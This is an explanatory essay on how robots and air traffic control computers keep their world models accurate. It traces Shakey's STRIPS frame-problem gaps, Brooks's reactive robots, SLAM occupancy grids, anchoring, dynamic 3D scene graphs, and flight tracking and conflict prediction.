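The operator for pushing a box shows how the model could go wrong without any surprise. The door between the clock room and the PDP room is in the clock room's south wall, and its opening runs from 25.8 to 30.8 feet along the east-west axis. Suppose the planner has Shakey push box 2 to the point (28, 17), just inside the clock room. The operator makes these changes:

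```
push(Box2, 28, 17)

delete:  at(Robot, any, any)      nextTo(Robot, any)
         at(Box2, any, any)       nextTo(Box2, any)
         nextTo(any, Box2)

add:     at(Box2, 28, 17)         nextTo(Robot, Box2)
```

The model treats the box as a circle with a radius of 1.5 feet, so the box covers 26.5 to 29.5 feet. That leaves gaps of 0.7 and 1.3 feet on either side, too narrow for the robot, which is about two feet wide. But no entry on the delete list matches `unblocked(PdpClockDoor, ClockRoom)`, so it stays in the store, and STRIPS can produce a formally valid plan to drive through the doorway.

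Another operator, `block`, could put the same box in the same place, but it deletes the `unblocked` statement and adds `blocked(PdpClockDoor, ClockRoom, Box2)`. So the same arrangement has two descriptions, depending on which operator the planner used to reach it. After an ordinary push, the planner couldn't use `unblock` to clear the doorway, because `unblock` requires the `blocked` statement, which the push doesn't add. The operator for pushing a box next to a door also fails to update these statements.

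The programs that moved the robot were separate from the planner's operators, so they might have repaired this error. Raphael and colleagues describe what each program changed in the model. The pushing routines updated the positions of the robot and the box and removed outdated `nextTo` statements. Only the blocking and unblocking routines replaced one door statement with the other.

Nilsson reprints a more general safeguard, a version of the dependency records he and Fikes proposed in 1970. The action routines had to update only certain "primitive" predicates, such as an object's position, and the dependency records were to handle the rest. `unblocked` is not a primitive, and in the printed model it is an axiom with no link to box 2's position. If somebody had linked it to the box's old position, pushing the box would have removed `unblocked`, even if the robot had pushed the box to a harmless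 corner. Removing `unblocked` also would not by itself have added `blocked`.

The published descriptions therefore don't include a fix for this case. The robot would probably not have driven into the box, because its route-finding program used the boxes' positions and sizes and would have found no path through. But because the clock room was a known room, the robot would not have taken a picture to look for an obstacle, and so would not have recorded that the door was blocked. PLANEX would still have found `unblocked` in the model and could have chosen the same step again.

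The model already contained the positions of the box and the door, which it needed to get this right, but it lacked a general law connecting them. Later work on the ramification problem tried to supply laws of this kind.

### What the designers fixed by hand

Much of Shakey's success depended on decisions that the designers had made before the robot moved:

- They painted the boxes in plain red, gray or white. Black would have given the camera better contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range finder.
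- They chose a floor without visible markings, and lit the rooms so evenly that there were almost no shadows. Dark baseboards made the edge of the floor easy to find.
- They measured the walls and doorways and typed in the coordinates. All the walls ran parallel to one of two axes.
- They decided which rooms could contain unknown objects, which boxes the robot could push, and which features could serve as landmarks.
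- They chose the predicates and wrote the operators, including what each one left out.

Some of this was a reasonable way to make progress in 1971. The team had hoped to use existing vision software, but Kuipers and colleagues recall that there was very little. Even so, Fikes and colleagues acknowledged that in typical problem-solving programs the level of detail was "set a priori by the experimenter", who chose the representations. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered this the central mistake.

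### Brooks's argument

Brooks argued in *Intelligence Without Representation* (written in 1987, published in 1991) that AI researchers were doing the hard part of the problem themselves. In his example, a hungry person sits on a chair in a room with bananas hanging out of reach. A researcher tells the program that the room has a chair and bananas overhead, and that people can stand on chairs. The program then has little to do except search for the right sequence of actions. A real room comes with no such list, so someone has to notice that one of the objects will support a person's weight, and ignore its color and style. Brooks thought this abstraction was the essence of intelligence, and that leaving it to the researcher hid the difficulty.

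The argument applies well to `pushable(Box2)`. STRIPS could reason correctly with this statement, but Shakey had no way to find out whether an unfamiliar object was pushable. When the robot encountered `BOX3`, the program assumed it was pushable.

Brooks also objected to the sequence in which such robots worked, turning sensor readings into a model, making a plan from the model, and then acting on the plan. If any stage failed, the whole robot failed, and the world could change while it was planning. He proposed to "use the world as its own model". A robot that measures the distance to a wall every second doesn't need to remember where the wall was, so it has no stored position that could go out of date.

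### Avoid, wander, explore

Brooks's first robot of this kind had a ring of 12 sonar sensors, which measured the distance to the nearest surface in each direction about once a second. He built its control system in three layers, testing each one before adding the next. All three ran all the time, and each connected sensing to movement in its own way.

The lowest layer made the robot avoid things. One small process stopped the robot if there was something straight ahead. Another treated each sonar reading as a force pushing the robot away, and added the forces together:

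$$\mathbf{F} = -\sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\mathbf{u}_i}{d_i^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance that sensor $i$ measures and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is a unit vector in that sensor's direction. A surface one meter away counts 16 times as much as one four meters away. If the total was large enough, the robot turned away from the obstacles and drove off. It avoided walls and people in the same way, and the calculation contains no name for either.

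The second layer made the robot wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random heading and added it to the forces from the sonar, so the robot moved roughly in that direction while still avoiding obstacles.

The third layer made the robot explore. When the robot was standing still, this layer looked for a distant open space and suppressed the wandering, because moving would make the observation out of date. It then sent a direction to the lower layers. They might steer the robot around a chair, so the third layer tracked how far the robot had traveled and corrected the direction until it arrived.

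Shakey's software also had layers, but most of them sent commands to the next one down. A failure in the planner therefore left Shakey with no actions to carry out, whereas Brooks's robot could still wander without hitting anything after its exploring layer failed.

Shakey and Brooks's robot differed less than his slogan suggests. The exploring layer of Brooks's robot stored a destination and an estimate of the distance traveled, and wheel slip could make that estimate wrong, as it could on Shakey. Shakey's action routines repeatedly scanned a table of conditions and performed the action listed for the first true one, so they did more than follow a fixed plan. But they tested those conditions against the stored model, while Brooks's lowest layer worked directly from fresh sonar readings.

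### What a robot can't sense

Shakey's second command is a good test of Brooks's argument. A robot like his could easily get around `BOX3`. But to move that box, a robot starting in the clock room has to know that the box exists, that it is in the mystery room, and that there is another way into that room, none of which its sensors can detect from where it starts.

The robot could find its way by trial and error. Suppose it is in the mystery room and wants to reach the clock room, but the direct door is blocked, so it chooses at random among the usable doors of each room it enters. Given the layout of Shakey's rooms, it will pass through seven doors on average, compared with two if it has a map. Wandering is only slow in a building this small, but it gets worse in larger buildings, and the robot still has to recognize the right room when it arrives. Most of the axioms that help here describe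 rooms and doors, and these rarely go out of date. Brooks's argument is much stronger against storing the positions of boxes that people keep moving.

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, replied to Brooks in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He accepted that a surprising amount of behavior needs no concepts if a creature's senses respond to the right features. But he listed activities that seem to require more, such as predicting what others will do, taking precautions against something not yet sensed, following a recipe or advice, and working out how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit in a new pot. In each case, the creature has to consider a situation other than the one it is sensing. A concept also lets it apply what it learns about one thing to others of the same kind, however different they look.

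Brooks could answer that evolution took far longer to produce insects than to get from insects to human beings, so researchers should start with perception and movement. Kirsh's examples don't refute this argument about where to start, but the argument gives little reason to expect that adding more layers of the same sort will eventually produce a creature that can follow a recipe.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, questioned whether the work had to begin with robots. In *Intelligence Without Robots* (1993) he agreed that researchers should test complete agents in real environments, but argued that an operating system or a database is also a real environment. He and his colleagues were building a "softbot", a program that acted on a Unix system by typing commands. A command that lists files served as a sensor, and one that moves files served as an effector. Files and users already have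 names, so a softbot avoids the hard problem of getting symbols from raw perception. But it still has to plan with incomplete information and keep its statements about files and users true, since it can't inspect every file and other people keep changing them. Brooks tended to treat the problem of getting symbols and the problem of keeping statements about them true as one.

Dreyfus shared Brooks's distrust of stored descriptions and praised the idea of using the world as its own model. But he wrote in 2007 that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. They responded to a few features that Brooks had chosen in advance, such as the distance to the nearest surface, and those features always had the same significance for them. A robot that can sense only distances never has to decide whether the color of a wall matters, so its success is no evidence about how a creature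 with richer senses would decide what matters.

Brooks objected that Shakey's designers had done the abstraction for it when they chose its predicates. The same objection applies to his own robots, because he did the abstraction when he chose their sensors and the connections between them. His choices did have the advantage that the robots constantly tested them against the real world.

### What became of the two approaches

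The Shakey project ended in 1972. Kuipers and colleagues attribute this to a change in the funding climate, and add that the robot's abilities had fallen short of the team's first ambitions. The builders already knew which assumptions they wanted to drop. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) say earlier research dealt with single robots pursuing single goals in static environments. In the project's annual report, *Artificial Intelligence*, Hart, Fikes and colleagues (1972) wanted the next system to plan how to gather missing information and to work in environments that people were also changing.

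Shakey's planning methods outlasted the robot. According to Kuipers and colleagues, most modern planners use STRIPS rules or something derived from them, though not the STRIPS program itself. Later systems that controlled a spacecraft and an underwater vehicle also separated the planner from the routines that carried out its plans.

Brooks's approach produced robots that were much faster and hardier than Shakey. His group built a six-legged walker called Genghis and a robot called Herbert that searched offices for empty soda cans. He also co-founded iRobot, which released the first Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. It had no map of the room and cleaned by spiraling, following walls and changing direction when it hit something. Vacuuming is a nearly ideal task for this method because dirt can be anywhere and going over the same patch twice does little harm.

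Brooks's own group soon added memory for tasks that involved returning to a place. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, built around 1990, recorded landmarks such as walls and corridors as it followed the edges of rooms, and could later find its way back to one of them. Each landmark was a small process that became active when the sonar and compass readings matched it. The map was spread across these processes rather than stored in a central list of axioms. But each process still represented a particular place that the robot might not currently be able to sense, so it could go out of date or respond to the wrong corridor.

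Many roboticists settled on combining fast reactions at the bottom, a planner with a stored model at the top, and a program between them to choose the next behavior. Nilsson, who had started from planning, also moved toward faster reactions. In the 1990s he and his students developed "teleo-reactive" programs, which resemble Shakey's tables of conditions but keep checking the conditions during each action. The robot continues an action only while its condition is the first true one in the list. If a box slips off the push bar, the program switches to another action at once instead of waiting for the push to end.

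The Roomba followed a similar course. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model that used a camera to map the home as it cleaned, so that it could cover the floor in orderly rows and, after recharging, resume where it had stopped.

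## How do robots now map rooms in which things move?

Shakey's designers measured the walls and typed in the coordinates, but a robot vacuum cleaner has to make its own map from sensor readings. Because its wheels slip, the position where it took each reading is always slightly uncertain. The robot needs its position to place a wall on the map, but it has to use the map to work out that position. Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) estimates both together. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (Cadena, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) reviews 30 years of this work and reports that it is in large-scale use and moving steadily into industry.

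### One estimate for the path and the map

Suppose the robot measures box 2 five meters straight ahead, tries to drive one meter toward it, and measures again. The box should now be 4.0 meters away, but the laser reads 4.2. If the typical error is 10 centimeters for the wheels and 2 for the laser, the most probable explanation is that the wheels slipped. The best estimate is now that the robot moved 0.81 meters and that the box is 5.01 meters from the starting point, so the second reading changes both the path and the map.

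SLAM does the same for a whole run. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, write the probability of a path and a map as

$$p(x_{1:t}, m \mid z_{1:t}, u_{1:t}) \;\propto\; p(x_1)\,p(m)\prod_{i=1}^{t} p(z_i \mid x_i, m)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} p(x_{i+1} \mid x_i, u_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the robot's position and heading at time $i$, $u_i$ is its movement command, $z_i$ is what its sensors measured, and $m$ is the map. The first two factors represent the program's initial assumptions. The first product measures how well the readings fit the path and the map, and the second measures how well the path fits the commands. Many programs search for the path and map that maximize the whole expression.

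The robot's state $x$ has a time index but the map $m$ does not, so the robot can be in a different place at each moment, while a single map has to fit every reading. The textbook explicitly assumes that walls and landmarks do not move. In the situation calculus, every fluent takes the situation as an argument. Here only the robot's state depends on time, so the map treats the location of box 2 as fixed, just like the fact that door 1 joins two rooms.

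Now suppose that the wheels gripped perfectly and somebody pushed the box 20 centimeters farther away between the two measurements. The readings would be the same, 5.0 and 4.2 meters. The formula can't represent a box that moves, so the program attributes the difference to wheel slip and places the robot 19 centimeters behind its true position. In *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments*, Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues (2026) list the usual consequences of assuming that objects stay still in homes, offices and warehouses, including less accurate position estimates, landmarks that don't exist, and eventually failed tasks.

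### The box that stays on the map

The map $m$ is often an occupancy grid, which Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes proposed in 1985. It divides the floor into small squares, or the room into small cubes, and stores the probability $p$ that each cell is occupied. A laser beam that ends in a cell is evidence of an obstacle there, and the cells it crossed on the way are probably empty.

Programs normally store the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, because updating then needs only addition:

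$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} + \ln\frac{p_z}{1-p_z}$$

A cell starts at $L = 0$, meaning even odds, and $p_z$ is the probability of an obstacle given the new reading alone. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, note that three widely used mapping programs, GMapping, Cartographer and SLAM Toolbox, update their grids this way by default.

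Suppose box 2 covers a cell and the robot takes 20 readings, each with $p_z = 0.7$. Each reading adds $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$. Then somebody removes the box, and each later reading has $p_z = 0.3$ and subtracts the same amount.

| Readings so far | $L$ | Probability that the cell is occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the box there | 16.9 | 0.99999996 |
| then 10 with the box gone | 8.5 | 0.9998 |
| then 10 more | 0 | 0.5 |
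| then 1 more | −0.8 | 0.3 |

After ten clear views of an empty floor, the program still gives a probability near 1 that the box is there. It takes 20 such views to bring the estimate back to even odds. The arithmetic is correct for a cell that never changes, where ten empty readings against 20 occupied ones would suggest a faulty sensor. Because the order of the readings doesn't affect their sum, a box that stood there and left produces the same final value as an unreliable sensor that alternated between hits and misses. At even odds that value is 0, the same as for a cell the robot has never observed.

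Some researchers store more than one number per cell to distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence, and use the conflict to detect moving objects. Berlenko and Krinkin compared such a method with ordinary log-odds after matching how strongly each responds to a single reading. With their main way of matching, log-odds gave slightly better probabilities, but the differences were at most 0.022 on scales from 0 to 1. They did not test whether the extra numbers help in other ways.

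The usual way to prevent overconfidence is to cap $L$. Berlenko and Krinkin give 10 as a common default, a probability of 0.999955. With that cap, the cell in the example would drop below even odds after 12 contrary readings instead of 21. Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013) chose much tighter limits of −2 and 3.5, or probabilities of 0.12 and 0.97, for *OctoMap*, a widely used program for three-dimensional grids. In their experiments, a hit added 0.85 to $L$ and a miss subtracted 0.4. After 20 hits, a cell would need 43 misses to become "free" without a cap, but only nine with it.

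The cap throws away evidence. A wall that the robot has seen in a thousand scans ends up with the same 0.97 as a box it has seen in five, and nine bad readings can erase either. Hornung and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a single reading can settle a cell's state, and the program can no longer filter out noise. They chose their limits by experiment, for places that mostly stay the same apart from people walking through or doors closing. The cap therefore amounts to a guess about how fast the world changes, applied equally to walls and boxes. Another program they describe, for robot arms, records a time for each cell and gradually clears old ones. This removes obstacles the robot hasn't observed recently, including some that are still there.

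With either method, if the cleaner moves a box overnight, the map stays wrong until the robot looks at the spot or the entry expires. The grid also has no names for objects. If someone slides box 2 across the clock room, some cells become empty and others become occupied, but nothing in the grid records that the same box caused both changes.

### Which chair is this?

Many maps store separate landmarks or objects instead of cells or alongside them, and the program then has to decide which of them each observation comes from. Gammelli and colleagues call this step, data association, the most fragile component in many systems. A standard rule is to predict where each stored landmark should appear and score each pairing by the squared difference between observation and prediction, divided by the variance. The program chooses the pairing with the lowest score, but if that score exceeds a threshold,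 it treats the observation as something new or discards it.

A robot's map stores two identical chairs at 2.0 and 3.0 meters along a wall, with a typical error of 0.2 meters. The robot then sees a chair at 2.4 meters. The scores are $(0.4/0.2)^2 = 4$ for chair 1 and $(0.6/0.2)^2 = 9$ for chair 2, so the program matches the sighting to chair 1 and adjusts that entry a little. But if a guest has carried chair 1 out of the room and dragged chair 2 along the wall, the map is now wrong in two ways, even though each of the program's steps was reasonable. The entry for chair 1 is attached to chair 2, which is misreference, and the entry for chair 2 describes an empty patch of floor, which is a stale fact.

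A mug that is on the kitchen counter in the morning and on a desk in the evening causes the opposite problem. The desk is far outside any sensible threshold, so the program adds a second mug. A designer can fix this by matching on appearance instead of position, but the program may then record two identical mugs as one. Better cameras don't help if the mugs are identical. Knowing that somebody carried one of them to the desk would help, but the robot usually didn't see that happen.

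Mistakes about whole places do more damage. When a robot returns to a place it has seen before, the program can add a constraint that two distant points on its path coincide. This is called a loop closure, and it is the main way to correct the small errors that build up along the path. A false one can wreck the map. Suppose the robot drives down a ten-meter corridor in ten steps of one meter, and the doorway at the far end looks just like the one at the start. The program concludes that it is back where it began. If it trusts this as much as each measured step, and looks for the step length $d$ with the smallest total squared error, it minimizes

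$$10(d-1)^2 + (10d)^2$$

The answer is $d = 1/11$, and the corridor shrinks to 91 centimeters. Gammelli and colleagues report that designers therefore often make programs reject doubtful closures, even if the programs then miss some real ones.

Programs also give less weight to any measurement that disagrees badly with the rest. Giberna and colleagues explain that this protects the map from passing people and other moving objects too, and early systems discarded such readings. Discarding them keeps the walls in the right place on the map, but it also removes the robot's evidence that the chair has moved.

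### Tying a name to a thing

To plan, a robot must also connect the chairs and boxes it detects with the names in its symbolic model. In *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) named this task anchoring and defined it as creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the sensor data from the object it names. Every robot with a symbolic component had to do this somehow, but they found no systematic study of it. They divided the task into finding an object that fits a description, tracking it while it is in view, and finding it again after losing sight of it.

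An anchor is a record that holds an object's symbol, the latest sensor data on it and the best current estimate of its properties. Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, describe a robot with a camera and an electronic nose that patrolled a corridor containing garbage cans. It created an anchor for each can it saw, then drove up to the can and sniffed it. Two green cans looked alike, but the robot had recorded a smell of ethanol for one of them. It updated the anchors with each new camera image as it moved and kept the smell on record, so it didn't have to sniff the can again. As with Shakey's boxes, though, the robot presumably would not have noticed if somebody had swapped the two green cans out of its sight.

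Removing an anchor is harder to get right than creating one. In the corridor, each anchor had a "life" value that fell whenever the robot failed to see the object in its expected place. After the experimenters took a can away, its anchor's life value ran out and the program deleted the anchor, including its record of the can's smell. Coradeschi and Loutfi call this a simple solution to a problem that is unclear even in principle, since a can may drop out of view because it has gone, because something is in front of it, or because of a camera error.

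*Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture* (Mininger and Laird, 2019) sorts possible anchoring errors into five types. The examples here use boxes.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| False anchor | Sensor noise produces an entry for a box that doesn't exist |
| Missing anchor | Box 2 loses its entry when something hides it |
| Misidentified anchor | Box 2 comes back into view and gets a new name |
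| Merged anchor | Two boxes side by side share one entry |
| Fragmented anchor | One long box gets two entries |

A planner that receives only names and properties can't easily detect the third error. If box 2's name changes to box 7, one box seems to vanish just as another appears. Mininger and Laird therefore gave their robot arm two sets of anchors, one taken directly from the sensors and one used for planning. Whenever the two sets differed, for instance by more than two centimeters in an object's position, the program tried to find the cause before changing the planning set. It could calculate whether the robot's arm was blocking the camera's view of a block, and it could look for the block where the robot was trying to put it.

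Mininger and Laird's experiments on a real robot showed that their system coped with noise and tracking errors, and that it did better when it could use more rules about how objects behave, such as that they don't vanish, jump from place to place or split. They admit that cutting an apple breaks one of these rules, and that an object can seem to jump when a person moves it. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues instead let the robot plan how to recover from an anchoring failure by gathering more observations.

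### Names and relations return

A 3D scene graph combines a map with a store of named objects. Its nodes stand for objects, rooms and other parts of a building, and its edges for relations between them. A small part of one might contain:

```
in(Study, Building)
in(ClockRoom, Building)
in(Box2, ClockRoom)
in(Desk1, Study)
on(Mug1, Desk1)
controls(Switch1, Lamp1)
```

Shakey's designers would have recognized most of this, but a program now fills in the statements from camera and laser data. The lowest layer of the graph that *Kairos* (2026) uses is a grid of small cubes that records the shape of surfaces. Higher layers contain nodes for places the robot can drive to, and a room node groups the places enclosed by a single region. The whole graph, including the grid, keeps changing as the robot explores.

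Some edges record the kind of knowledge that was hard to express in frame axioms. An edge from a switch to a lamp, for example, records that the switch controls the lamp. An extension of OctoMap groups a table with the objects on it, so that moving the table in the model moves the objects too.

Older scene graphs could label only the kinds of object on a fixed list, but many recent ones have an open vocabulary. They use a vision-language model, a network that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are close together when the phrase fits the picture. The program stores a list with each object. A robot asked for "something to wipe up a spill" can then find the paper towels even though no designer wrote a rule about spills. This solves much of the problem of Shakey's fixed predicates. It helps much less with reference, because the numbers describe what kind of thing an object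 is, and two identical mugs get nearly identical numbers.

The geometric half of such a system usually records how uncertain each position is, but Giberna and colleagues report that in the most common design this uncertainty hardly reaches the graph above. An object in a badly measured corner gets the same confidence as one in a well-measured room. How sure the robot should be of `on(Mug1, Desk1)` when it is unsure where the mug and desk are remains largely an open question. Errors reach the graph more easily. If a program mistakes a passing person for part of a wall, it may shift the wall in its map and so change the shape of the room.

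### Moved, new or gone

Giberna and colleagues distinguish changes by how long they take. People walk past while the robot watches, furniture and mugs move between visits, and builders alter the rooms themselves over months or years. The changes between visits matter most for a household robot's symbolic model, and the robot sees only their results. Khronos, one system they review, handles the first two kinds of change separately, with a fast process for what is moving now and a slower one for lasting changes.

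Many scene graphs handle neither. *Learning to Evolve* (2026) calls their typical failure "map-once-query-forever", in which the robot scans the house on the first day and answers every later question from that scan.

To update the graph, a program has to compare what it sees with what it should be seeing. The hard case is absence. Not seeing the mug is evidence that it has gone only if the camera is pointing at the place where it should be and nothing is in the way. *LOST-3DSG* (2026) turns this into a short procedure. For each object the camera detects, the program looks for the best match among the stored objects:

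1. If there is no match, it adds a new object.
2. If there is a match and the new position is a plausible one for it, it updates the stored position.
3. If there is a match but the position is not plausible, it marks the old entry as uncertain, takes it out of the main store and adds a new object.

Then the program works out which part of the room the camera can see and removes any stored object there that should have been detected but wasn't. It keeps the entries for objects outside that region. While the robot is first exploring, the program skips the plausibility check and the removals.

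The researchers tested this at three levels of difficulty. The second level included partial views and objects that disappeared while out of the robot's view. The third used a smaller space in which objects moved often.

| Level | Objects | Detections | Deletions | Position updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 21 | 20 of 21 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 13 of 14 |

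Overall, the program got 17 of 18 position updates right but only 7 of 9 deletions. That fits the idea that absence is harder to establish than movement, although nine cases are far too few to be sure. These figures count only correct changes to the store, and a robot with a correct store could still drop the mug.

FOUND-IT++, the system described in *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* (2026), can act on the changes it detects. It builds a scene graph in real time and saves it. In a later session, it resumes from the saved graph and checks which objects relevant to its task have appeared or disappeared. In a cluttered workshop, a robot using it detected that a roll of paper towels had moved and put it back in its original place. This is a good demonstration of the full cycle of storing a fact, detecting a change and acting on it, but a single example gives little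 idea of how often the cycle works.

The way a program detects changes determines which changes it misses. Several earlier systems compare shapes or colors, and *DGSG-Mind* (2026) argues that this can fail when the lighting changes, one object hides another, or two objects have similar shapes. It also notes that DovSG, one of these systems, depends on aligning its measurements accurately with the old map, and that another, DynamicGSG, needs a separate source for the camera's position. If that position is wrong, a program can mistake its own error for moved furniture. The system in *DGSG-Mind* checks shape, appearance and meaning together, then rebuilds only the part of the map that changed.

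*Learning to Evolve* describes a humanoid robot that corrects its map on the way to its goal. The robot revises a region of its memory when what it senses there doesn't match. This saves time compared with other systems, which may need to revisit a room or rescan it periodically, but the map stays unchanged for parts of the house off the route.

All these systems rest on assumptions that a busy household can break. They need a good estimate of the robot's position, which they get from SLAM, and SLAM needs a background that mostly stays still. They can recognize a moved object only if it looks different enough from its neighbors. Giberna and colleagues add that the systems they reviewed mostly don't handle objects that change shape, such as blankets or bags. They also list as an open problem the lack of datasets and tests that judge a model by how well a robot performs its tasks when things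 change. An obvious test would be to measure how often a robot succeeds at fetching things, rearrange the house while the robot is switched off, and measure again.

Even a program that made no mistakes would learn only about places the robot has looked at. If the cleaner takes box 2 to the basement, the robot can discover in the clock room that the box is gone, but not where it went. Some systems therefore store predictions as well as observations. *3D Scene Graphs* (2026) mentions approaches that give probabilities for where objects may be later. Giberna and colleagues describe Belief Scene Graphs, which add "blind" nodes for things the robot expects to exist but hasn't seen. The program infers these from which objects usually occur together, so it may well suggest looking for a box in a storeroom, but it can't tell whether a box found there is box 2.

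## How does an air traffic control computer keep track of an aircraft?

An air traffic control computer can tell airliners apart more easily than a robot can tell boxes apart, because each airliner's transponder identifies it every few seconds. The computer also has a plan for each flight before takeoff. But people have to type in some of the most important entries in its record, and those entries stay accurate only if people keep updating them.

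### From filed plan to landing

Flight 123's record begins before takeoff, when the airline files a plan to fly from Boston to Chicago. NATS (2023), the company that controls most British airspace, describes how this works in Europe. A plan includes the callsign, aircraft type, speed and intended route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent, checks the plan and forwards it to the countries concerned. Britain receives it about four hours before the aircraft is due. A program extracts the British part of the route and passes it to the flight data processing system. NATS traces that system back to a similar American one. If the automatic feed stops, the system still has four hours of plans, and staff can type in more. Typing is so much slower that NATS had to restrict traffic when the extraction program failed in August 2023.

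An American air traffic control computer assigns transponder code 4271 to Flight 123. A controller gives the code to the pilots, who set it on the transponder. At this point, the computer's entry for the flight describes only what is planned. Shortly after takeoff, a radar receives a reply containing 4271. The computer looks for a flight plan with that code, checks that the aircraft is roughly where the plan would put it, and labels the radar target "Flight 123". The plan is now paired with a track, which is the computer's running estimate of the aircraft's position and velocity.

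The Federal Aviation Administration tracks aircraft with two main systems, according to its request for proposals to replace them (FAA, 2025). STARS tracks aircraft around airports, and ERAM tracks them at the 20 centers that handle high-altitude flights. Flight 123's record therefore moves from STARS to ERAM as the aircraft climbs, and back to STARS near Chicago.

Each center divides its airspace into sectors. London's has 32, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detailed simulation of that airspace. Supervisors combine these sectors into 5 to 15 larger blocks, depending on traffic, and one controller normally gives the instructions in each block. Before an aircraft crosses into the next block, the two sides agree on where, at what altitude and at about what time it will cross. Standing rules settle many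 of these agreements automatically. The first controller then tells the pilot to change radio frequency. The record may briefly name the new sector while the pilot is still on the old sector's frequency.

When Flight 123 lands, its radar returns stop, and the program closes the record and frees the code for another flight. The flight plan specifies where the aircraft should disappear from radar, so the program can interpret its absence, which a household robot has trouble doing with missing objects. If the returns stop over Lake Erie instead, the controller knows at once that something is wrong with the equipment or the aircraft.

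### Measured and stated

Some of the information in the record comes from sensors on the ground or in the aircraft, and the rest comes from people, who say or type what they intend.

| Entry | Where it comes from | How it can become false |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Radar, or the aircraft's satellite navigation | Measurement error or lost reports |
| Altitude | The aircraft's altimeter, through the transponder | Faulty equipment |
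| Transponder code | The pilots' setting | A wrong digit |
| Route | The flight plan, with later amendments | A change that nobody enters |
| Cleared altitude | The controller's entry | A change that nobody enters |
| Controlling sector | The handover between controllers | A pilot on the wrong frequency |

Pepper and colleagues make nearly the same division in their simulation. Each aircraft has a physical state (position, altitude, heading and airspeed) and a set of attributes such as its callsign, clearances, intentions and controlling sector. The British tracking system updates the physical state about every six seconds, using several kinds of radar and ADS-B, in which aircraft broadcast positions they have worked out from satellites. An error in position usually lasts a few seconds. Clearances aren't refreshed this way, so a wrong cleared altitude can stay in the record until somebody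 notices it.

Some transponders now also send the altitude that the pilots have selected on the autopilot, so the computer can check part of what the pilots intend to do. If a controller has cleared Flight 123 to 37,000 feet and the selected altitude is 39,000, a program can alert the controller before the aircraft climbs too far. The program can't determine whether the pilots misheard or the controller typed the wrong number.

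### Turning reports into a track

Position reports are noisy and sometimes missing, so the program doesn't simply plot the latest one. It predicts where the aircraft should be and then moves the prediction part of the way toward the report. In one of the simplest tracking filters, with predicted position $x_p$, reported position $z$, speed $v$ and time $T$ between reports, the new estimates are

$$\hat{x} = x_p + \alpha\,(z - x_p), \qquad \hat{v} = v + \frac{\beta}{T}\,(z - x_p)$$

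At 480 knots, Flight 123 covers 0.8 nautical miles in six seconds. Suppose the next report puts it only 0.6 miles farther on. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the program estimates that the aircraft has moved 0.7 miles and lowers its speed estimate to 468 knots. Smaller values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ smooth out more noise, but they make the track lag behind when the aircraft slows down or turns. More elaborate filters recalculate these weights as they go, and may run separate predictions for straight flight and for turns.

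This applies the law of inertia to velocity instead of position, so by default Flight 123 keeps the same speed and direction. If the reports stop, the program continues the track by prediction alone, which controllers call coasting. After 30 seconds, it will have moved the label four miles without a new report. That does little harm if the aircraft flew straight on, and the program drops the track if the gap lasts too long.

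For data association, the program uses much the same rule as mapping robots do with chairs, and normally accepts a report only if it falls close to a track's predicted position. This works well until two aircraft appear close together on the display, which can happen even when they are safely separated by altitude. Some radars detect only echoes, which contain no code or altitude, so two aircraft whose paths cross look much like two that approach each other and then turn away. If the program chooses the wrong interpretation, it attaches each callsign to the other flight's aircraft, and later reports still fit both tracks.

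Transponder codes prevent most of these swaps. But the codes are most needed when aircraft are close together, which is also when the aircraft's replies can overlap at the antenna and become unreadable.

Codes are also scarce. Each of the four digits runs from 0 to 7, which gives $8^4 = 4{,}096$ combinations, and some have fixed meanings, such as 7700 for an emergency. The United States alone handles more than 40,000 flights a day, so each code has to serve about ten of them on average. Flights can safely share a code only if they are far enough apart in time or place. Newer transponders also have a 24-bit address, which allows $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, values. Authorities can therefore give every aircraft its own address, and a radar can interrogate one aircraft at a time so that the replies don't overlap.

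A transponder's address identifies an aircraft, while a flight plan describes one flight. The aircraft that flies as Flight 123 today may fly to Denver tomorrow with the same address but a different callsign. Newer transponders also send the callsign, but the crew has to enter it and sometimes mistypes it. The program can use the address to reliably recognize an aircraft it detected six seconds ago, but to match that aircraft with the right flight plan, it still depends on something a person assigned or typed.

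### Predicting a conflict

En route controllers usually keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. At 480 knots an aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so controllers can't wait until two aircraft are close before acting.

Suppose Flight 123 is flying west at 480 knots, 80 miles from the point where its route crosses Flight 456's. Flight 456 is flying north at the same speed and altitude, 76 miles from the same point. If neither changes course, they will be closest after 9.75 minutes, when Flight 123 is two miles short of the crossing and Flight 456 is two miles past it. They will then be 2.8 miles apart, so the computer warns the controller.

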